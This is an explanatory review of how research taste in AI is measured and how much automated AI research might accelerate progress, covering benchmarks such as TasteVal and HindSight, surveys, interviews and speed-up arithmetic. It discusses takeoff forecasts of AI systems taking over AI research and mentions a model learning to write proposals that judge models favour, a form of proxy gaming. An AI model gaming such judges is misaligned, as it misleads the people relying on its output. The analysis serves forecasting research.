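# Measuring AI research taste and how much automated research could speed up AI progress

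## What research taste and research speed-up mean

Research taste is the judgement of which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It matters in artificial intelligence because progress comes largely from experiments in which researchers change a model's training data, design or training method and measure whether the model improves. Each experiment uses computing power ("compute"), and a laboratory always has more changes worth considering than it has compute to test.

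AI companies now give part of this work to their own models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It concludes that the leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones, and that engineering, especially coding, was among the areas where the models helped most. Whether this help makes AI progress much faster depends partly on whether the models can exercise judgement as well as write code.

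### One experiment from start to finish

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments, includes a sample task that shows where judgement comes in. The researcher has to train a small language model on nine languages, including German, Mandarin, Basque and Zulu. The available data is about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web pages, which contain articles but also plenty of menus, cookie notices and spam. The researcher can choose at most 500 million of these tokens for training. The model's design and the training program are fixed, apart from a few settings. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text, with each language weighted equally.

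Before any of this, somebody had to decide that choosing training data for a multilingual model was worth the effort, a step called problem selection. A laboratory that spends a month on this question leaves other questions unstudied, and even flawless work on it is worth little if the lessons from a model of 33.5 million parameters fail to hold for a commercial model thousands of times larger.

Experimental taste applies once the problem is given. The sample's first experiment is deliberately simple, to provide a reference point for later ones. It gives each language about 55.5 million tokens, takes the pages in the order they come, and filters nothing. Equal shares are still a bet, because the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. The model therefore sees the Zulu pages between four and five times, but sees less than a twentieth of the Mandarin. The description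 also specifies measuring the error in each language as well as the average, because the next decision will depend on these errors.

The next step is implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment that somebody has already chosen. In TasteVal, a separate AI agent called the Coder assembles the 500 million tokens, starts the training run, checks that the finished model loads, scores it and writes a report. A program that miscounts tokens would ruin the result even if the idea were good. Jaffe and Sherburn keep research decisions separate from implementation by using a monitor, which rejects any description that contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. They also allow the Coder's report to give numbers but no explanations or suggestions.

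The researcher needs taste again to interpret the results. Suppose the error is far higher in Zulu than in German. The model may have stopped learning from the repeated pages, which would call for fewer repeats, or most of the Zulu pages may be boilerplate, which would call for a filter. Suppose the researcher tries the filter and the average error falls slightly. That drop could be noise, so the researcher needs to know how much the error varies when the model trains on the same pages in a different random order. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants measured this kind of run-to-run variation in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than it.

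Real laboratories divide the work less cleanly. Toner and colleagues assign hypotheses, experimental design, the interpretation of unexpected results and the allocation of compute to research scientists, and coding, monitoring and debugging to research engineers, but note that the two jobs overlap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work down further in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It divides the work that calls for taste especially finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about these tasks. On this view, people use taste throughout a project, whenever they have to decide what the next block of compute is for.

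Choosing among ideas also differs from producing them. A researcher might rank five proposed filters for the web pages perfectly but never think of placing the cleanest pages at the end of training. Good judgement can make up for mediocre ideas, given enough of them, but a researcher can't choose an idea that hasn't been proposed. A test that consists of picking which finished proposal worked therefore measures only the ability to choose. TasteVal provides a problem but no proposals, so its scores mix the two abilities. It does not test problem selection.

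### Algorithmic efficiency, experiment compute and the ECI

Research of this kind raises algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The paper's simplest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly a factor of 2.5 each year.

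For current models the rate is much less certain, partly because figures for the training compute of models since 2024 are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of 3x per year for pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and of 3.5x and 10x per year for the whole training process. Another study finds a gain of 1.5x per year for small models and 2.5x at the frontier.

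Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Analysts often multiply it by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", which treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable. The finding that efficiency grows at different rates at different scales is a reason to doubt that they are fully interchangeable.

Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory spends on trying out research ideas, rather than on training the final model or running AI researchers. People who say that compute limits AI research usually mean experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into training that did not directly shape any released product.

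Much of the literature measures a model's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's work to derive a conversion in which multiplying effective compute by ten adds about 15 points, and doubling it adds about 4.5. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore appears as a straight line when the ECI is plotted over time, which makes the index convenient for checking whether progress has sped up.

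The scores still depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal tests, and its scores differ from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks (where a model works through many steps on its own), while advanced mathematics counts for more in Epoch's. A model could improve quickly on one index and slowly on the other, and neither measures research taste directly.

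### Four quantities called a speed-up

Claims that AI makes research "three times faster" can refer to any of four quantities. The simplest is time saved on a task. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used transcripts of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times faster in January 2026. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the staff's real gains.

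Uplift in a person's output is usually smaller than the speed-up on a single task. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes her coding four times as fast. If she does exactly the same work as before, it takes her 25 hours instead of 40, so she is 1.6 times as productive. But she will probably write more code now that it takes less time. If she still codes for 20 hours, she produces four times as much code, and her week's output would have taken 100 hours without AI. That makes her 2.5 times as fast on the work she now does. The extra code is less valuable to her than the original code, because she does no more thinking and writing than before. If the value of her work is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work, that value has doubled.

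METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, shows that in general, under some simplifying assumptions, uplift on old tasks (here 1.6) is at most uplift in value (2), which is at most uplift on new tasks (2.5). In *Formal Uplift*, the note's mathematical companion, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where uplift on new tasks far exceeds uplift in value. An interactive dashboard for one's data might be an example, because it is slow to build by hand, quick to build with AI, and not very important to the project. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was 3 times, while the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

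The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves with AI help than without it, across a laboratory or a whole field. Doubling every researcher's output need not double the rate of improvement, because their experiments still have to run on the same chips. The multiplier also does not measure the overall pace of capabilities, because models also improve when companies train them with more compute, and that compute does not grow faster merely because algorithms improve faster.

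This last conversion is a weighted average. If algorithms supply half of progress and compute growth the other half, tripling algorithmic progress only doubles the total pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). An even split is a convenient but reasonable assumption. Training compute grows 4.5 times a year, so an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year would supply about 42% of the growth in effective compute, and a gain of 10 times a year about 60%. Across that range, tripling algorithmic progress would raise the total pace by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2.

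The table shows all four quantities for the invented researcher. It assumes that all her colleagues gain as much as she does, that the fixed stock of chips limits the progress multiplier to 1.5, and that algorithms account for half of progress.

| Quantity | What it compares | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Hours for one coding task, without AI and with it | 4 |
| Uplift in a person's output | Value of a week's work, with AI and without it | 2 |
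| Progress multiplier | Rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, with AI and without it | 1.5 |
| Pace of capabilities overall | Growth in effective compute, with AI and without it | 1.25 |

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates a speed-up from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, he takes the square root of 8 to get an uplift of about 2.8. With compute held fixed and given a little under half the weight in research, this becomes a speed-up of about 1.8 in research and development. If that figure is the progress multiplier and algorithms account for half of progress, the total pace of progress rises by a factor of about 1.4.

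The starting figure of 8 may be too high, because AI-written code may be wordier and some of it may be unnecessary. Kwa's central guess for the uplift is closer to 2.5, and his colleague Nate Rush objected that Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric.

Confusing the last two quantities can change a threshold substantially. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. Kwa interprets this as the pace of research and development, excluding increases in compute, and estimates that doubling it would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. If "overall pace" included gains from growing training compute, doubling it would require algorithmic progress to triple, and by the same rule researchers would have to be more than seven times as productive.

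Kwa also distinguishes serial from parallel uplift, a difference that can be lost when uplift is reported as a single number. A serial uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast, while a parallel uplift of 2 means that it is as useful as having twice as many researchers. The two differ when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, because a second team cannot start the fourth experiment while the first team is waiting for the result of the third. A laboratory that already has hundreds of people working in parallel may therefore value the same uplift number quite differently depending on whether it is serial or parallel.

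### Why forecasts depend on taste

A laboratory might have enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, five of which lead to an improvement. AI that codes faster might let the staff prepare 200 experiments, but the chips could still run only 100. If better judgement about which experiments to run raised the number of successes to ten, the laboratory would gain as much as it would from doubling its chips and choosing experiments as before. Taste also saves compute when a researcher can predict a result without running the experiment, or recognises early that a run is failing and stops it.

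Jaffe and Sherburn build their measure on this equivalence. Their compute multiplier is the compute an expert needs to reach a score divided by the compute the tested researcher needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours on a chip and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Each participant has one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean reaching it in the same time on half the hardware, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. The multiplier also applies only to the tasks, compute budget, Coder and group of experts used to measure it. A company with thousands of chips and many projects running at once works under different conditions, so its gain from better taste could be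 larger or smaller.

Forecasters have long treated experiment compute as an input to AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), earlier models by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI combined experiment compute with the share of research tasks that AI had automated and the compute available to run that AI. Jaffe and Sherburn write that in the AI Futures Project's model, the speed of progress after AI has taken over all coding depends heavily on how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. Before their benchmark, they write, forecasters used expert judgement to set the values for taste.

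## What researchers estimate about taste and bottlenecks

Much of the expert judgement behind these forecasts comes from a few small surveys and sets of interviews. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their AI 2027 scenario about AI systems taking over AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report a survey they ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research at their company would go if everybody there were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. For research taste alone, leaving engineering skill aside, the median answer was 3.25.

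Kokotajlo and Lifland interpret the comparison as holding compute fixed. On that reading, a lab where everyone had the best person's taste would learn about three times as much from the same chips as a lab where everyone had median taste.

### Replacing the actual staff or an all-median staff

A real laboratory already employs its best researchers, who contribute more than their share, so raising everybody else to their level would make it less than 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company sits halfway, in multiplicative terms, between an all-median company and an all-best one. It is 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company, and the all-best company is 2.5 times as fast again (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). Nobody in the survey answered this version of the question. The 2.5 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 5.

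Which figure to use depends on who is being replaced. If a company replaces its human staff with AI copies that all match its best researcher, the figure is 2.5. If the company has already automated its research with copies of a median-level model and then upgrades that model to the level of its best researcher, every worker improves at once, and the figure is 6.25.

The sample is only eight friends of the authors, all of whom were guessing about companies that have never existed. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top researchers as a sign that ability varies widely. This pay suggests that companies see large differences between people, but we can't tell how much of it reflects taste rather than engineering skill, leadership or the cost of losing someone to a competitor.

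### Extending the gap beyond human researchers

The AI Futures Project's later model, which replaced this forecast, uses the ratio between top (99.9th percentile) and median researchers as one of three inputs to estimate whether better taste alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The model sets this ratio at about 3.7, based on a later survey of 12 people.

The model's estimate for AI systems with better taste than any human assumes that each standard deviation (a unit of spread) of skill multiplies taste by the same factor. On a bell curve, the best person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If that person has 3.7 times the median taste, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would be roughly three of these gaps above it, so it would have 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times median taste (about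 45 without rounding 3.1 down to 3). The figure of 50 is about 14 times the taste of the best human researcher.

The 12 answers can be used to check the assumption that the factor is constant. If it is, the gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of the two was 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. Both are close to 1, so the assumption fits what these respondents believe about people.

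The extrapolation has no such support at nine standard deviations, because a bell curve would put only about one person in nine quintillion that far out, and nobody has ever worked with such a researcher. Errors in the starting figure also grow, because the calculation cubes it. A starting gap of 2.5 times would give about 16 times median taste, and a gap of 5 times would give 125 times.

The returns might also follow a different pattern above the human range. Noise in experimental results limits how well anybody can predict which idea will work, and the model includes a ceiling on taste that slows its growth far above human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that ceiling to be very high. Their earlier forecast put the room for improvement in choosing experiments at 1,000 times or more, because they see no sharp tapering among the best researchers and no reason to think humans are near the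 limit of intelligence. However, the absence of tapering across three standard deviations is weak evidence that there will be none over the next six.

A separate problem is how to combine the taste of many people. The model takes the average across the laboratory's researchers. Suppose three people in a staff of 1,000 have 3.7 times median taste and everyone else is at the median. The average is then 1.008, and losing all three would lower it by less than 1%. That is hard to believe if those three decide what the other 997 work on. The model's developers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time. They noted that a more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person or AI controls.

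The choice of averaging also conflicts with the earlier estimate of 2.5. Under the model's assumptions, the average researcher has about 1.09 times median taste, so giving everyone top-level taste would multiply the real laboratory's taste by about 3.4. The halfway rule from the earlier forecast would give 1.9. The lower figure is more plausible if leaders already pass their judgement on to everyone else. An AI would then add little until its taste exceeded the leaders', even if it beat the median researcher, but beyond that point it could improve every project at once.

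### What researchers expected in 2024

Interviews give less precise numbers than these surveys but more of the reasoning. For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for about an hour each. Four had experience with large language models at frontier companies or leading open-source projects, and two of the eight were graduate students. Owen asked about their daily work and what AI might automate in the next five years. He also showed them two tasks that AI systems could not do at the time: modifying part of a language model and testing the result, and tracking down a timing bug in GPU code.

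Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, though they take up little dedicated time, far less than engineering and debugging. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

The eight researchers disagreed about how much AI would automate. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% a very optimistic upper limit.

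Four participants named reliability as an obstacle, since checking an unreliable agent's work can take as long as doing it. Four named open-ended planning, and three named reasoning over long documents or large programs. Two named deep reasoning, such as foreseeing how one design decision will affect the rest of a system, and two named novelty. Some participants expected substantial progress on the first three obstacles within five years, but nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty did. Three thought companies might prefer to use scarce chips for experiments and larger models if automated researchers needed a lot of compute to run.

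The two optimists made the most accurate predictions about implementation. By 2026, the TasteVal benchmark could rely on an agent to turn written descriptions into finished experiments, at least small ones. The interviewees also correctly predicted that coding would be automated first. But the interviews are now dated, so they provide little evidence about how well current models plan or interpret results.

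One objection applies however good the models are. Two participants said that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. One argued that writing the code yourself shows you all the decisions in it, which helps later when something goes wrong. If so, a researcher who saves time by handing over all the coding may also lose some judgement.

### What would still limit a fully automated laboratory

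Owen's participants mostly discussed partial automation. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, instead starts from full automation. It reports on interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have the same abilities as the original and work 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

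The researchers first estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone. They then estimated how long 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress would take, and discussed possible ways around any bottlenecks. The table gives their estimates for the overall pace, for better-designed experiments (an estimate that applies only to the experimental part of a project) and for better allocation of staff and chips. Some researchers gave answers for other periods.

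| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Better-designed experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x for 3 years' progress, 3x for 30 years' | 15% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 3.3x for 5 years' progress | Less than removing all bugs (1.5–2x) | About the same as removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20x for 60 years' progress | 2–4x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 10x for 3 years' progress, about 3x for 10 years' | 2–5x | Little effect |
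| 5 | 3x for 3 years' progress, 5–10x for 10 years' | 10–15% faster | 5% faster |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously. All five estimates are far below 900.

The disagreement about better-designed experiments is largely about taste. The copies have no more talent than the originals, but much more time to think about which experiments to run. One researcher expected little from this, because many people are already good at choosing experiments, noise limits how much better anyone can get, and past experiments are a poor guide to future directions. Another believed that a few experiments probably account for most of the value, and that more thinking would let the laboratory run more of those. Another suggestion was that AI systems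 could read the entire research literature, which no person can.

Running smaller experiments is another way to save compute. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time needed to code them, so fast AI coders could test many more ideas. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2 or the original GPT. A lab that screened ideas only on small models would discard such a method. Researchers therefore need research taste to choose the smallest scale that still gives a reliable answer.

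The researchers' estimates for individual sources of speed-up don't always match their overall estimates. Researcher 3's lowest estimates for removing bugs, improving design, shrinking experiments and allocating resources multiply to 400, but this researcher expected an overall speed-up of 20. Researcher 5's highest estimates for the same four sources multiply to only about 1.5, compared with an overall estimate of at least 3. The sources overlap and apply to different parts of a project, so they need not multiply exactly, but gaps this large suggest that the individual numbers are rough impressions. Forethought also recruited all five researchers through its authors' professional networks, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

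### Putting a number on the compute bottleneck

Kokotajlo and Lifland try to estimate what such a workforce could do with a fixed stock of chips. If everyone works 30 times as fast, each hour of a researcher's work has a thirtieth as much compute. To estimate how much this would slow research, they use two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about a quarter said that ten times as much compute would speed up their research by less than 20%, while 37% said it would more than double their speed. A Slack poll of six AI safety researchers also asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their current compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times their current speed.

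Frontier research uses more compute than most safety research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. Extending this from a tenth of today's compute to a thirtieth, they conclude that research would slow to about 22% of its current pace. Researchers who work 30 times as fast, with a thirtieth of today's compute for each hour of work, would therefore make progress about 7 times as fast as today (30 × 0.22). The formula they give yields 26%, not 22%, which makes the multiplier nearly 8. The choice of 0.4 matters much more than this error. With the same formula, the multiplier would be 14 using the poll's median of 0.6 and less than 3 using its lowest answer of 0.2.

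They then multiply the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They got the 3 by listing ways extra researchers could help, such as watching experiments as they run and stopping the uninformative ones early. On these guesses, making every researcher as good as the best would help almost as much as having 30 times as many. Finally, they lower the result to account for blind spots that identical copies would share, which gives an estimated progress multiplier of 26.

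Kokotajlo and Lifland find it reassuring that a second method gives 24. This method starts from the Forethought interviews, which they summarise as a speed-up of about 5 in overall AI progress. They double this to isolate algorithmic progress, because growth in training compute supplies about half of current progress, and then multiply by the same 2.5 used in the first method. Because both methods use this factor, their results are not independent. The methods also give different multipliers for the scenario they share, in which 30 faster copies replace each employee. The first method implies about 21 (7 × 3), and the interviews imply about 10. The totals match only because the first method then includes a deduction for lack of diversity and the second does not.

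## Tests that ask models to predict which research will succeed

One way to test research taste is to show a person or a model several research ideas, ask which will do best, and compare the answer with what happened. This is more direct than surveys and interviews, which record what researchers believe about taste. Because the results are already in the literature, a test can contain thousands of questions without anyone running new experiments. Some tests define success as a higher benchmark score, others as more citations.

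### Predicting which of two methods will score higher

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which each question describes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety training). The model being tested must predict which idea will do better on a set of benchmarks.

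The questions come from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model extracted the goal, the competing ideas and the results from each paper, then summarised each idea without the results. Papers often describe rival methods in only a line or two, so Wen and colleagues summarised each rival from the paper that introduced it. They paired ideas only if the same paper compared them, because results from different papers may reflect different settings or data. The winner is the idea that did better on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

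The dataset has 6,000 pairs of research ideas for training and 1,585 for testing. In every test pair, at least one idea came out after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth.

The prediction system has two parts. One searches for papers from before June 2024 and summarises what they imply about the two ideas. The other is a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 older pairs. The system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52% with the same search results, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about the same. These models are now more than a year old, so the 52% is weak evidence of what current models can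 do without fine-tuning.

GPT-4.1's score of 52% may be better than chance, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Guessing separately each time would score 25% on average, and guessing once per pair and keeping the answer would score 50%. In general, the chance level is half the share of pairs in which the model picks the same idea both times. If GPT-4.1 picked a different idea when the order changed in 30% of pairs, its chance level would be 35%, and a score of 52% would show some ability.

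For a human comparison, 25 researchers who work on language answered questions about 45 of the pairs. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-scoring person on each topic raises the human figure to 27 pairs, but this overstates human accuracy because those people were picked after their scores were known. With 45 pairs, the margin of error on the system's score alone is about 14 percentage points either way. Researchers would also spend much longer than nine minutes choosing a project, and could consult colleagues and run small pilots.

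The low human score fits one Forethought interviewee's point about noise in experimental results. But the 77% on the full test suggests the outcomes are partly predictable, even if people struggle to predict them in nine minutes.

A fine-tuned model could reach 77% accuracy by learning a shortcut, most obviously by picking the newer idea, because a paper's own method usually beats the older methods it is compared with. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea also made little difference. They then tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring more mathematical or more specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The system therefore uses some of these features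 but does not depend on any one of them, although Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out shortcuts they didn't think of.

The system was also tested on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. These came from an earlier study, in which an AI agent proposed about half of the ideas and human experts proposed the rest, and researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Each idea was paired with the standard method it was meant to beat, which left 33 pairs after ties were removed. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. If 21 of the 33 new ideas lost, always picking the standard method would have scored just as well.

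These accuracies imply that prediction could reduce the compute needed for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of rival ideas, wants the better idea from each pair, and needs the same compute to test any idea. With 77% accuracy, it can test only the predicted winners and end up with the better idea in 77 pairs after 100 experiments. To do as well without predictions, it would have to test both ideas in 54 pairs and one randomly chosen idea in each of the other 46, which takes 154 experiments. The laboratory would therefore need about 1.5 times as much compute without the predictor, or about 1.3 times as much if the predictor were 63.6% accurate. Both figures use random choice as the baseline, so a laboratory whose staff already choose better than chance would gain less.

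Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested whether much smaller models can also learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and kept 869 for testing. Each question concerns the result on a single benchmark, rather than on the majority of several. Like Wen and colleagues, they counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever was shown first. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters, and the better one, Qwen3-8B, outscored GPT-5 on their main test.

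| Model | Main test (language tasks) | Later papers in other fields | Wen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to give only an answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to reason before answering | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 without fine-tuning | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

Mule and colleagues say that guessing would score 25%. A model can score below that if it tends to pick whichever idea comes first, because its two answers then contradict each other when the order is swapped. Training largely removed this bias, and the trained models answered consistently in more than 85% of pairs on the main test. A model that consistent would score at least 42.5% by guessing, which is half of 85%.

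The main test also isn't strictly a forecast, because its pairs cover the same years and many of the same benchmarks as the training pairs. A model can learn from the training pairs which kinds of method did well in a given period, even though Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both sets. On 705 pairs from 2024 or later in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the trained versions in the table scored 46–49%, about the same as GPT-5. If they were as consistent on these pairs as on the main test, they beat chance by only a few points.

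The last column is better evidence that the skill transfers, because Wen and colleagues built their test separately and none of its ideas appear in the training pairs. Mule and colleagues compare their 67.5% with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system scored higher, at 77%, but it had trained on the same kind of pairs and could search the literature. Qwen3 is a 2025 model, so its training data may include some of the test papers.

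The version that scored 67.5% gives little insight into why it picks one idea over the other. Its explanations became shorter during training and were often superficial. For example, an explanation might be that one idea was better because it was more recent, even though neither description contained a date.

### Predicting citations and awards

These comparisons test experimental taste better than problem selection, because a method can beat its rivals on a benchmark that hardly matters. Other tests use the attention an idea later received as a measure of whether it was worth pursuing.

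*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, tests models on 38 papers from January to March 2024 about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for language models. It ranks the papers by citation velocity, the average number of citations per month over the first 15 months. Models read a one-paragraph description of each paper's idea, without the results, and choose between ideas two at a time. These choices are turned into a second ranking. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, so random choices would average 0 and perfect agreement would score 1.

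Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which would gather citations faster. Longer summaries hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. The developers treat 0.525 as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and conclude that the models don't have it. But no person has taken the test, which the developers call a key weakness, and they do not claim that the models are worse than people. If experts would also score near zero, a score much lower than 0.525 could already be superhuman.

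Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results from a much larger test. They built 696,758 training pairs from scientific papers published up to 2024, matching the two papers in each pair by subfield and approximate date, and trained models to pick the one with more citations. To score on a test pair, a model had to pick the right paper in both presentation orders, so chance is 25% if the two guesses are independent and at most 50% if they aren't. On 728 test pairs, their best model reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.7% for GPT-5.2, neither of which was trained specifically for the task.

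Two features make this test easier than *TastyBench*. In every pair of the main test, the winner has at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more, whereas a laboratory's hardest choices are between ideas that look about equally good. The models also read the papers' abstracts, which usually state the main results, so they judge finished work rather than proposals.

Training helped less on papers published after the training period. The accuracy of one version with about 30 billion parameters rose from 66.3% to 80.6% on the main test, but only from 71.6% to 78.2% on 514 pairs of papers from 2025. The 2025 pairs had wide citation gaps, with one paper from the most-cited quarter of its subfield and the other from the least-cited quarter.

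*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models a fixed collection of older papers and data, cuts off their internet access, and asks about later events. In one task, models pick which of four 2025 papers from the same conference will have the most citations by that autumn, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Letting models search the older papers and run code on them raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points on average. Other tasks ask about awards, researchers' next topics and benchmark scores. Across all tasks, the 11 models scored between 31% and 56% when allowed the most steps.

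In the awards task, models predict which of four outcomes a 2025 paper achieved: acceptance to the secondary "Findings" track, acceptance to the main conference, an outstanding-paper award or a best-paper award. Random guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 33.6%, and several scored far below 25%. Some of the low scores may reflect unfinished runs rather than poor judgement. Across the benchmark, 29% of the 1,759 runs that Ye and colleagues examined ran out of steps without giving an answer.

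### Scoring ideas that a model proposes

In all these tests, the model only chooses among ideas it is given. Tong and colleagues also trained a second model to propose follow-up projects that their citation predictor would favour. In 81.5% of cases, three other language models preferred its ideas to those the same model produced before training. However, nobody carried out the ideas, and the judges were told to pick the paper with more citations. The result therefore shows only that the model learned to write proposals that other models rate as likely to be cited, a limitation that Tong and colleagues partly acknowledge.

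*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) checks proposals against real papers instead. Jiang had a Llama model propose 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half the ideas, the model started from a specific paper and could search the literature up to June 2023, and for the other half it received only the topic's name. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea's score depends on the citations and conference of its most successful match, and an idea with no match scores zero.

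Of the ideas that drew on the literature, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Their average score was 0.297, which is 2.5 times the others' average of 0.119. Most of this difference comes from matching more often rather than from matching better papers, since the average scores among ideas with a match were about 0.37 and 0.28. The share of matches depends on how much similarity counts as a match, so there is no natural chance level. At a looser threshold, nearly every idea matched and the gap almost disappeared. Starting from a specific paper may simply make a proposal more concrete, and so more similar in wording to real abstracts.

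Jiang also had a separate language model judge the ideas, and it rated the two groups almost identically, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas that drew on the literature, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower against later papers (a correlation of −0.29). It gave 8 out of 10 to a broad game-theoretic framework for alignment that matched none of the later papers. A laboratory that used such a judge to filter thousands of automated proposals might fill its experiment queue with ideas like that one. Still, some of the novel ideas may have been good but never tried. Jiang accepts that his method undervalues revolutionary ideas and says that it measures how well a system anticipates real research trends.

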